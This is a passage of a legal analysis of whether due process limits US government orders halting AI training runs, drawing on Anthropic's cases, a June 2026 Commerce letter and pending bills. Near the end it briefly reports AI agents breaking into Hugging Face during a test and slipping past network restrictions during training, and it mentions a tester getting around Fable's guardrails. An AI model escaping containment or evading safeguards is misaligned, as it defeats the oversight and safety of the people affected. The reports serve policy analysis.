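The difference in wording explains much of the result. The majority read section 4713 as not requiring a hostile motive, while the dissenting judge thought that it, too, required malicious intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that the court asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable. The court resolved ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers'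 questions at one agency, and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would breach its terms. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during active operations could cost lives.

The majority also avoided the factual mistake about Anthropic's access to the model, which had mattered so much in California. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could limit military operations even if the company could not access the model afterward. If that is the relevant risk, correcting the mistake would not have removed it.

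Section 4713 requires certain procedures before an exclusion, and the department did not follow them. The majority called this harmless error, according to Mondaq. That is hard to reconcile with *Hesai*, in which the same court had refused five weeks earlier to treat a missing opportunity to respond as harmless. The cases may differ because Anthropic had already argued with the department at length over its usage restrictions, so a court could be more confident about what the company would have said. If other courts follow that approach, a developer that has discussed a danger with officials for months may find it harder to challenge the lack of formal notice before they acted.

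The courts also disagreed about motive. The California judge found that the government had acted largely because of Anthropic's public criticism. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the section 4713 order resulted from the company's refusal of a contract term and not from its advocacy. The two cases had much the same facts and record, so how much a court defers to officials can matter as much as the evidence.

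Neither dispute was clearly over by mid-November 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm note dated 13 November, reported that Anthropic had challenged the D.C. Circuit's ruling. The judge in California had made her injunction permanent, and the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) reported no further action in that case. The section 4713 designation remained in force.

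Both designations excluded Anthropic from government work but did not stop it from training models or selling them to other customers. In the California case, Anthropic also claimed a property interest, but the judge did not decide that claim because the liberty interest was enough. A developer facing a training halt would therefore still have to show what liberty or property interest the halt took from it.

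How quickly the court ruled would matter to such a developer even if it eventually won. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. The California court blocked the measures 17 days later, whereas the D.C. Circuit took 30 days to refuse interim relief and 200 days to decide the case. A developer with a month of training left could still save the run after 17 days, but after 200 it would probably have had to abandon the run or start again.

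## Whether a training run is a protected interest

The California judge who ruled for Anthropic relied on a liberty interest under the stigma-plus test, which requires a damaging label, and a training halt might not carry one. The developer would then have to show that stopping the run deprived it of another interest the Due Process Clause protects. Otherwise, the government would owe it no hearing. *Hodel* gives little help, because the Court assumed that the mine operators had a protected interest and went straight to the question of urgency.

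### Entitlement and hope

The Supreme Court's *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) is the starting point for identifying property. A Wisconsin state university hired David Roth to teach political science for one academic year, ending on 30 June 1969. That winter it told him that it would not rehire him, without giving a reason or offering a hearing. The trial court weighed his interest in the job against the university's interest in acting summarily, and ruled for him.

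The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to three. Justice Stewart wrote that the nature of an interest determines whether due process applies at all, while weighing interests helps determine what form a hearing should take. To have property in a benefit, a person needs more than "a unilateral expectation of it" and must have "a legitimate claim of entitlement" that comes from a source outside the Constitution, such as state law. Roth's appointment entitled him to the job until 30 June and to nothing after that. Roth pointed out that the university rehired most teachers on one-year terms, but this practice did not entitle him to another.

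A developer cannot establish a property interest just by showing that a halt would cost it $100 million or that officials never interfered with its earlier runs.

*Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), decided the same day, shows how an informal promise can create an entitlement. Robert Sindermann had taught in Texas state colleges for ten years, the last four at Odessa Junior College on one-year contracts. The college's faculty guide said it had no tenure system but wanted each teacher "to feel that he has permanent tenure" as long as his work was satisfactory. The Supreme Court held that "mutually explicit understandings" can create a property interest, and that Sindermann must have a chance to prove that this passage and some state guidelines amounted to tenure in practice. Proving it would entitle him to a hearing but not to reinstatement.

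A developer could rely on *Sindermann* if an agency had published guidance promising not to stop runs that passed certain tests. A friendly conversation with an official would probably not be enough.

The government's best case on this point is the Supreme Court's *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005). Jessica Gonzales had a restraining order against her estranged husband. In June 1999 he took their three daughters. She called the police repeatedly, but they kept telling her to wait, and he murdered the girls. Under Colorado law, officers "shall use every reasonable means to enforce a restraining order", but the Court held 7–2 that she had no property interest in enforcement. Justice Scalia wrote that a benefit is not an entitlement if officials may grant or deny it at their discretion, and that police have long had discretion even under laws that seem to require an arrest.

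A statute that lets officials decide whether to stop a training run doesn't change who owns the machines, just as a car still belongs to its owner when the police have discretion over whether to tow it. *Roth* described the property that due process protects as extending "well beyond actual ownership of real estate, chattels, or money", which presupposes that ownership is covered. A government lawyer might argue that the officials' discretion means no developer is entitled to finish a run. But Gonzales wanted the police to do something for her and Roth wanted the university to employ him, while a developer using its own machines only wants the government to leave it alone.

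### The developer's own chips and buildings

A developer's strongest claim is therefore to the use of chips and data centres that it owns. The government could answer that a halt leaves the developer in possession of them and forbids only one use. The developer could still use the same chips to run existing models for customers, for example.

That answer is relevant to how much the developer has lost, but it does not show that the developer has lost nothing. The owner in *Doehr* could live in his house despite the lien, and the Court still found a deprivation.

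Nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers other people, and the government could argue that a training run is therefore not a protected interest. But that argument assumes the run is dangerous, which is what a hearing would be meant to settle. North American had no right to store rotten poultry for sale, yet the owner could still go to court to prove that the poultry was good. Similarly, the Supreme Court said in *Roth* that the welfare recipients in *Goldberg* had not yet shown that they were eligible for benefits but had a right to a hearing at which they could try.

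### Rented computing time

Many training runs use chips that the developer doesn't own. A developer that has reserved computing time under a contract has an enforceable right to it, whereas Roth had no right to his job after 30 June. But the developer's right extends only as far as the contract. If the reservation ends on 30 June and the government halts the run on 10 June, the developer loses 20 days of computing time. It has no right to time in July, even if the run needed it. And if the contract lets the provider suspend service whenever a regulator asks, the developer may have given up most of its claim.

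The developer faces a larger difficulty if the government sends its order to the cloud provider. *Castle Rock* relied partly on *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), a case about residents of a nursing home that the government had found unfit for public funding. The residents had no right to a hearing, because their loss was "an indirect and incidental result of the Government's enforcement action" against the home. The government could argue that a developer's loss is also indirect and incidental when the provider has to switch off the chips.

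This argument would be convincing if officials closed an unsafe data centre and a training run was one of the jobs running there, but much less so if they ordered the provider to stop one named developer's run. The developer would then be the target, and the government should not be able to avoid giving it a hearing by addressing the order to the provider. *O'Bannon* does not squarely resolve that situation, because the enforcement there was aimed at the nursing home itself.

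### The partly trained model

Developers normally save copies of a model during training and can keep its numerical weights secret. The Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets are property under the Takings Clause if state law recognises them as such, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's digest of *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984). The case concerned test data that a pesticide maker had given to federal regulators. A developer could argue that a half-trained model is at least as valuable as such data, and that it loses value while competitors keep training.

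But a halt does not reveal the secret. A trade secret is property because its owner can keep others from using it, and a developer with a saved copy on its own servers can still do that. Falling behind competitors is a commercial loss, and *Monsanto* does not say that a trade secret includes a right to improve it. The claim would be much stronger if the order required the developer to delete the model or to give the weights to an agency that might disclose them. Officials who want to avoid this dispute should let the developer save its work before training stops.

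### The activity of doing business

The developer might also say that the government has taken its business, but the Supreme Court's decision in *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid Postsecondary Education Expense Board* (1999) makes that hard to argue. A New Jersey bank that sold college savings certificates accused a Florida agency of making false claims about the agency's competing plan. Whether the bank could sue the state depended partly on whether false advertising deprived the bank of property.

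Scalia, writing for five justices, said it did not. A business's assets, including its goodwill, are property, but "the activity of doing business, or the activity of making a profit" is not. He called the right to exclude others the hallmark of a protected property interest, and the bank had no right to exclude competitors from the market.

Justice Stevens (1999), dissenting in *College Savings Bank*, thought that doing business was a form of property, roughly what accountants record as goodwill. He wrote that a state's "deliberate destruction of a going business is surely a deprivation of property". The majority did not really disagree about destruction, since destroying a business usually means taking its assets too. The opinions differ more about a company that keeps all its assets but earns less.

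A developer that claimed only lost profits from a future model would probably lose under *College Savings Bank*. But the decision does not defeat a claim based on the chips, because a halt restricts how their owner may use them. Scalia stressed that the false advertising in that case had not touched any of the bank's assets. A careful lawyer would plead the lost use of the chips first and mention profits only as a measure of the harm.

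The developer could instead claim a liberty interest. Under *Roth*, liberty includes the right "to engage in any of the common occupations of life", but someone who loses one job and is free to look for another has not lost his liberty. Stopping one run would leave the developer free to train other models, so this claim would become serious only if the government barred the developer from training altogether.

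### How a licence could change the claim

If no law requires a licence for training, training is lawful without one, and the developer's claim depends on ordinary ownership and contract. In that case, the government has given no permission that it could withdraw.

A licensing statute would change this. Once the law forbids large training runs without a licence, owning the chips no longer includes a right to use them for an unlicensed run. What the developer could claim would then depend heavily on the terms of the licence:

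| Terms of the licence | What the developer could probably claim |
|---|---|
| The agency may revoke it only for stated reasons | A protected interest until the licence expires |
| The agency may revoke it at will | No protected interest in keeping the licence |
| It covers one run and ends on a fixed date | A protected interest until that date, but none in an extension |
| It covers one stage of a run, and the agency must renew it if the model passes set tests | A protected interest in the current stage, and a claim to be heard about renewal |

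The last row is based on a footnote in *Roth* about *Goldsmith v. Board of Tax Appeals* (1926). The board had published rules on who could practise before it, and had refused to admit a lawyer. Chief Justice Taft wrote that the rules gave the lawyer an interest protected by due process, although he had never been admitted. The Court decided the case on other grounds, so this is not a firm holding, but it suggests that an agency with published criteria may owe a hearing to applicants as well as licence holders.

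In *Loudermill*, the Supreme Court held that the legislature decides whether to create an entitlement, but the Constitution determines the procedure for taking it away. A legislature therefore cannot grant a licence that creates an entitlement and also provide that the holder gets no hearing.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider these questions for a system in which developers would need government approval to train or release a model. Mark, of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want such a system to survive in court. They think courts are unlikely to find a protected interest in developing a model that does not exist yet, but warn that money spent on design and preparation could create an expectation of an entitlement even before training starts.

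They therefore advise legislators to state in the statute when the entitlement begins and what a developer may expect before, during and after holding a licence. They would start certification as early as the idea for a model. They would also avoid indefinite licences, because a licence that lapses unless renewed in time does not create an indefinite entitlement.

Most of this advice follows from *Roth*. The paper's concern about earlier spending is harder to support, because spending money in the hope of a licence does not entitle an applicant to one. The paper acknowledges that such spending might matter under the Takings Clause, which it does not analyse. It also says little about the developer's ownership of its chips, which would be the developer's main argument if no licensing law existed when the government acted.

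Mark and Scher's recommendations also conflict with each other. They want the statute to set clear standards for approval and denial in case the First Amendment covers AI models. Under *Fuentes*, a statute that allows officials to act first should also have clear standards. But the more tightly a statute defines when an agency must approve a run, the stronger a developer's claim to an entitlement becomes. Congress could avoid creating an entitlement by giving the agency complete discretion, but the scheme would then be easier to attack under the First Amendment and *Fuentes*. Congress would usually be wiser to accept that the licence is property and provide a quick hearing.

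Their summary calls the due process concerns about approval rules "negligible", which is too optimistic. Later in the paper they say, relying on *Bell*, that a court may require a hearing before an agency revokes a licence. In an emergency, they think a court would probably let the government revoke the licence before the developer had a full opportunity to be heard, since courts have allowed summary action against diseased food and unpaid taxes, and uncontrollable AI would be far more dangerous. But they say a court would allow this "only with evidence of an impending emergency". That condition is important because the size of a possible disaster does not show that a particular model is likely to cause one, or that it will do so before anyone can hold a hearing.

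### One developer or all of them

A developer with a clear property interest may still not get its own hearing if the halt applies to everybody. The distinction between general rules and individual orders comes from two Supreme Court cases about Denver taxes.

In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city paved a street and charged the cost to the owners of the land along it. The owners could submit written objections, but the city council set the charges without hearing from them in person. The Court held that they had a right to argue their case, however briefly, and to offer evidence if necessary.

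In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), state officials raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%. A landowner challenged the increase because it had not been given a hearing, and lost. Justice Holmes wrote that when a rule applies to "more than a few people", it is impracticable to give everyone a direct voice in it, so they have to rely on their political power over the people who make the rules. He distinguished *Londoner*, where the city's action concerned a small number of people who were "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds".

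Unlike an order to one developer, a 90-day halt on every run above a stated amount of computing power probably requires no individual hearing under these cases, even if an agency imposes it under a statute. Ordinary administrative law might still let developers comment on a proposed rule. But Mark and Scher recommend that Congress exempt AI approval rules from that process to save time, and *Bi-Metallic* suggests that the Constitution would not require a chance to comment if Congress did so.

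If the rule covers only four companies, Holmes's practical argument no longer applies, because an agency could easily hear all four. His political argument is still fairly good. Four large technology companies can probably get a legislator's attention more easily than a Denver landowner could in 1915, though they have few votes and may be unpopular.

The reason for the halt is a better guide to whether each company should get a hearing than the number of companies affected. In *Londoner* the council had to decide how much each owner should pay for the paving, and an owner might know something useful about his or her own lot. The Denver valuation depended on whether property across the city was undervalued. If a halt rests on a judgment about all models above a certain size, facts about one company will seldom change the answer, so a hearing for each would prevent few mistakes. If it rests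 on what happened in one company's laboratory, that company needs a chance to dispute the facts, even if the order is written as a general rule.

A court would be suspicious if an agency set the threshold just below the size of one developer's run and just above everyone else's, or if it announced the rule the day after an incident at one company and let it expire when that company's run would have ended. A rule that also covers future developers is easier to defend, because the agency cannot know whom it will affect.

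A developer that officials had singled out could also complain of unequal treatment. Mark and Scher discuss *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), in which a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from one homeowner before connecting her to the water supply, but only 15 feet from her neighbours. The Supreme Court let her sue even though she belonged to no protected group. Mark and Scher think a developer would be very unlikely to win on this ground, but they advise regulators to record why they treated one company differently.

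Even a truly general halt would leave some individual questions. A developer might argue that its run is below the threshold, or that the agency has counted two separate runs as one. Those are facts about a particular company, so under *Londoner* the company should get a chance to prove them.

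## Whether a halt to AI training would meet the conditions

No US official appears to have ordered a training halt, so no court has ruled on one. The closest event is a letter that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic on 12 June 2026, after which the company withdrew two models from all its customers. The letter restricted access to finished models and left Anthropic free to train new ones. But it targeted one developer, took effect the same evening and relied on a claim of technical danger that the developer disputed, as a training halt probably would.

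### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It told Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "by any foreign national", in any country, including the company's own foreign employees. Mythos 5 was a powerful model that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations, and Fable 5 was a public version with extra guardrails. Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

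The letter imposed an "is informed" licence requirement. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce can impose one by telling a particular company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. Commerce cited 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which covers military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China, and 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

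The legal authority was doubtful, because the letter covered foreign nationals from every country and did not identify a military-intelligence use. It is also unclear whether answering a foreigner's question is an export. Within the United States, sharing technology with a foreign national counts as an export only if somebody "releases" it to him, and a person who uses Fable never sees the numerical weights that make up the model. The government could respond that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, a process called distillation. But the Harvard Law Review points out that sharing a program's machine-readable code does not count as this kind of export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

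Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was at least plausible, because the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify. But he noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. House members presumably thought existing law did not cover it.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both sides (reportedly Amazon) had shown how to get around Fable's guardrails, and that this could make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and sent the letter after the company refused. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow weakness that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known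 about these before Fable's release, and that other public models had them too.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic give a limited group of vetted users access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June Commerce lifted the controls entirely, 18 days after they began. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had negotiated instead of suing. A lawsuit might not have been quicker, since the California court took 17 days to block the designations in *Anthropic v. Department of War*.

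### The customer's lawsuit

One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, did sue. It makes software for lawyers, and its developers include Canadians who work from Canada. It filed its complaint in the federal court in Washington on 23 June (docket number 1:26-CV-02225). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond the export-control statutes. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and signalled that it would seek an injunction.

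No ruling in the case appears to have been published. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the government could argue that there was nothing left to decide. It made that argument in an earlier dispute about computer files for printing guns, after the agency involved had stopped regulating the files' export under its arms rules, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State* (2023). A developer challenging a 30-day training halt could face the same argument once the halt ended. Courts sometimes decide such cases anyway, if the dispute is likely to recur and would always end too soon for a judge to rule.

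Legion's due process claim would also have been open to an objection that Anthropic's would not. The order was addressed to Anthropic, so the government could argue that Legion's loss was indirect, like that of the nursing-home residents in *O'Bannon*.

### Later orders and two pending bills

The government has issued newer AI orders since June, but none stops a training run. On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove the Chinese model DeepSeek from their systems, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). That order governs what the government itself uses. On 16 November Commerce issued an interim rule to stop foreign companies from getting around chip controls by renting computers in third countries, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.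 The rule is general and does not name a developer.

Congress also has not given officials the power to halt training. Two House bills from July 2026, the *FRONTIER Act* and the *AI Kill Switch Act*, would give officials emergency powers over AI systems.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Trigger | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A serious incident that has already happened, outside testing |
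| What the order can stop | Development, release or internal use of a model | Mainly the operation of a system already in use |
| Hearing before the order | Notice and a chance to respond, unless the risk is too imminent | None |
| Review by the agency | Hearing and decision within 30 days of a request | Request within 48 hours, answer due within five days |
| Duration | At most 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | No stated limit |
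| Review by a court | None of the first order, except for some constitutional claims | Federal appeals court, on a petition within 60 days |
| Highest civil penalty | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

Neither bill had passed by 26 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that day that the AI Kill Switch Act was in committee and that a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act had outlined revisions. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government makes the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

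The FRONTIER Act is the closer template for a training halt. It would be the only lawful way for the executive branch, including the President, to restrict a leading developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not enforce another letter like the one in June if they based it on that risk.

The bill's weakest point is court review. Until the Secretary issues a final order, a court may hear only a claim that "this section", or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. That clearly covers a challenge to the statute itself, but it may not cover a claim that officials applying the statute denied a developer due process. On a narrow reading, officials could stop a training run for 45 days before any judge could consider that claim. The mine operators in *Hodel* could go to court sooner, as soon as the Secretary refused temporary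 relief.

### A 30-day halt under the Fuentes conditions

Suppose Congress passes a simpler statute that lets an official order a 30-day halt to a named training run if she finds in writing that continuing it would put the public in imminent danger. The order takes effect on receipt. One evening she issues an order without warning, after government testers examine a saved copy of a half-trained model. The developer owns its chips, so assume it has a protected interest in using them.

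Preventing mass injury is an important public interest. It is harder to show that stopping the training run is "directly necessary" to protect that interest, because that depends on when the harm would occur. If the danger is that criminals will use the finished model, officials can forbid its release and let training continue. If the danger is theft of the weights, a thief could steal the saved copy even after a halt, although further training might make the weights more valuable to him. A halt is most clearly necessary if the model could do harm during training.

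AI agents have already reached outside systems during training and testing. In July 2026, an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast reports that the breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI reported that an agent had slipped past network restrictions during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, though no serious harm seems to have followed. A ban on release would not have prevented either incident.

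Whether a halt meets the condition of prompt action depends on the facts and on how the statute defines "imminent". Under the mining statute, a danger was imminent if people could be hurt before the problem could be fixed. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of disaster. Read literally, this definition might cover a model today because of harm it could do in two years, since the *risk* is already present. Officials could then act before holding a hearing even when they had plenty of time to hold one first, which is the fault Justice Stewart found in the Florida and Pennsylvania laws.

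Officials might instead claim that they needed surprise to stop the developer from copying the model elsewhere. Under *NCRI*, they would have to justify that claim for the particular company. The June letter would have been hard to defend on that ground. According to Sacks, the administration had already asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable, so the company knew what officials wanted. If officials had time to make that request, they probably had time to send their evidence and wait a few hours for a reply.

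The imagined statute mostly meets the condition about officials, because a public official decides in writing about a particular run. The words "imminent danger" are broad, but the Court accepted loose standards in *Hodel* and *Fahey*. Congress could reduce the doubt by borrowing from the FRONTIER Act, which requires a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Act also lists the kinds of conduct that count, such as an unsupervised cyberattack. By comparison, the June letter stretched a rule about military intelligence to cover everyone without American citizenship or residence.

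### The same halt under Mathews balancing

The private interest is the use of the chips for 30 days, and the government has some evidence that a developer can bear a pause. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks) for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A developer that saves its work can therefore stop training and resume it later, and can use its chips for other jobs in the meantime.

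These pauses are weaker evidence of how much a forced halt would harm a developer. Each company decided what to pause and for how long, and rivals that pause at about the same time lose less ground to each other. An order against one developer gives the others a month to catch up or pull ahead. Legion said of losing Fable that AI moves so fast that a company cannot recover ground lost during an interruption, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. That is only an allegation, but it is easier to believe of a developer whose main product is its next model than of Legion.

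The risk of error is probably high at first. The testers must predict what a partly trained model will do after more training, or judge whether something it did in a test would matter outside the test. In June the two sides disagreed widely about how serious a flaw was, even though it had been demonstrated. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* complained that the government had no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. Published methods would help. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to apply any that exist before making a full finding, but not before issuing a first, provisional order.

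A reply from the developer could catch some mistakes quickly. For example, government engineers could have checked, perhaps within a day, Anthropic's claim that the vulnerabilities were already known. The controls ended after 18 days, but that does not prove the order was a mistake, because Anthropic spent that time trying to meet the government's concerns.

The government's interest is in avoiding whatever harm might happen while officials wait. The inequality from the discussion of *Mathews*, (p₀ − p₁) × L > C, shows how much depends on that. All of these figures are invented:

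- Officials acting alone would be wrong in 30 cases out of 100. A three-day hearing beforehand would reduce that to 10.
- A mistaken halt costs the developer $4 million a day, or $120 million in all. Nobody refunds the money, and no later ruling arrives before the halt ends.
- The feared disaster would cost the public $50 billion. Averaged over all the runs that officials want to stop, there is 1 chance in 1,000 that it happens during the three days and that an immediate halt would have prevented it.

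The benefit of a prior hearing is then (0.30 − 0.10) × $120 million = $24 million. The cost of waiting, ignoring the expense of the hearing itself, is $50 billion ÷ 1,000 = $50 million. Officials may act first because the cost of waiting exceeds the benefit of the hearing.

With the other figures unchanged, the calculation favors holding the hearing first if the chance of disaster during the wait is below about 1 in 2,100. It also favors a prior hearing if a mistaken halt costs the developer more than $250 million, which a leading company might well claim once it counts the loss of its lead over competitors. A more accurate hearing would not change the result by itself, because even one that caught every mistake would save only $36 million.

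The chance of disaster matters most, and nobody knows how to measure it. If an official says the disaster would be 100 times worse, a chance of 1 in 100,000 is enough to justify acting first. A court that accepted such estimates without evidence would never require a prior hearing. A court would do better to ask what the testers saw and why they thought three days mattered.

### Changing the facts

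The table changes one part of the invented example at a time.

| Change | Benefit of hearing first | Cost of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $24 million | $50 million | Halt first |
| The danger is months away, so the chance of disaster during the wait is 1 in 100,000 | $24 million | $0.5 million | Hearing first |
| The developer can reply in writing within 12 hours, which prevents half as many mistakes | $12 million | About $8 million | Written reply first |
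| Containment costing $1 million prevents nine-tenths of the expected harm during the wait | $24 million | $6 million | Hearing first |
| A later hearing ends any mistaken halt after five days | $4 million | $50 million | Halt first |
| Officials want to renew the halt for another 30 days | $24 million | Almost nothing | Hearing first |
| Officials have stopped the run and want to delete a model worth $1.5 billion | $300 million | Almost nothing | Hearing first |

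A written reply catches fewer mistakes than a hearing, but it is worth having because it is much faster. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach by requiring notice and a chance to respond unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger rules them out. The explanation would give a judge something specific to review. Having to write it would also make officials consider, before they act, whether they could wait a few hours.

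Containment could mean cutting the run off from the internet, limiting what the model can do, or having inspectors watch it. A developer would cite *James Daniel Good* to argue that the government should try such measures first. The government would have a good answer, because in the September incident the agent got past a restriction meant to contain it. Officials could reasonably refuse to trust similar controls at the same company until someone had found out why that restriction failed. They would have less reason to distrust the controls at a company where they had worked.

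Renewing the order without a hearing is much harder to defend than issuing it without one. By day 30 officials have had a month to hold a hearing, and the training run has already stopped, so waiting to hear the developer's side puts nobody in danger. The FRONTIER Act is largely consistent with this. It bars a second provisional order on the same facts, and if the developer has asked for a hearing in time, the Secretary must decide its case before issuing a 90-day order. But she can renew the 90-day order any number of times, as long as she makes a new finding each time.

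The bill's first hearing may still come too late. A developer that asked for one on the day it received the order could wait 30 days for a decision on an order that can last only 45. That is close to the problem in *Barchi*. The government would cite the 90-day limit in *Mallen*, but no grand jury or other independent body would have reviewed the evidence against a model. In the imagined 30-day halt, a decision on day 30 would be useless, so the hearing would probably have to take place within the first week.

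Deleting the model is different because nobody can undo it. Once the run has stopped, officials can usually secure the saved copy and hold a full hearing before anyone erases it. The AI Kill Switch Act requires developers to preserve the weights after an emergency order. Weights do not spoil, unlike the food in the frozen poultry case, which the government could cite to defend immediate deletion. Immediate deletion would make sense only if officials could not secure the copy, for instance because thieves already had access to the computers that held it.

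If no statute authorises the halt, the developer should win before a court reaches any of these questions. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) notes that no single federal law governs AI development, so officials would have to adapt a law written for another purpose, as Commerce did in June. Export controls suit training even less than they suit access, because a company that trains a model on its own American computers sends nothing abroad. Officials could still disrupt a run by barring foreign employees from the weights, which Rozenshtein considers the clearest use of the existing rules.

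Officials might also get a halt by asking for one. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request two weeks after the June letter. A developer that agrees to a request will struggle to show that the government took anything from it. It would have to prove that officials left it no real choice. General Electric failed to prove this about clean-up orders, even though the statute set penalties for not complying.

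### Arguments for and against upholding the halt

A government lawyer defending the 30-day halt would start with *Hodel*, in which the Court upheld a power to stop an industrial activity immediately, even though inspectors had made expensive mistakes. The lawyer would argue that a training halt could prevent far more deaths than a mine closure, and that the developer would get its model back undamaged, while the mining company lost its coal. The lawyer would add that officials need only a reasonably reliable basis for acting, and that Congress doesn't have to wait for an AI disaster like Buffalo Creek before it legislates.

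The developer's lawyer would answer that most summary-action cases involved dangers or facts that an official could check. An inspector can see a cracked dam and a clerk can count traffic convictions, but officials would have to infer the danger of a training run from tests that experts dispute. The lawyer would add that the government lacks the practical excuse for skipping a prior hearing that helped wartime rent officials and Milwaukee's traffic officers, because only a few companies train the largest models and an official could reach any of their lawyers within the hour.

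She would also point to June as a reason not to leave the decision to officials alone. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, and that Secretary Hegseth, whose department was fighting Anthropic in court, celebrated the order. These facts do not prove that the order was a punishment, but a rule that made officials disclose their evidence and let the company name comparable models would make it harder to disguise a punishment as an emergency.

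The government has the better argument if the developer challenges the statute as written, because a court can easily imagine a training run that officials must stop immediately. But if officials had been worried for days and never asked the developer to respond, the developer has the better argument against that particular order. Officials could avoid much of the risk of losing such a challenge by stopping the run for 24 hours, sending the developer their test results with the order, and hearing its response before deciding whether to extend the halt for the other 29 days. Using the invented figures, a mistaken initial order would then cost $4 million instead of $120 million, and the public would still be protected while the developer responded.
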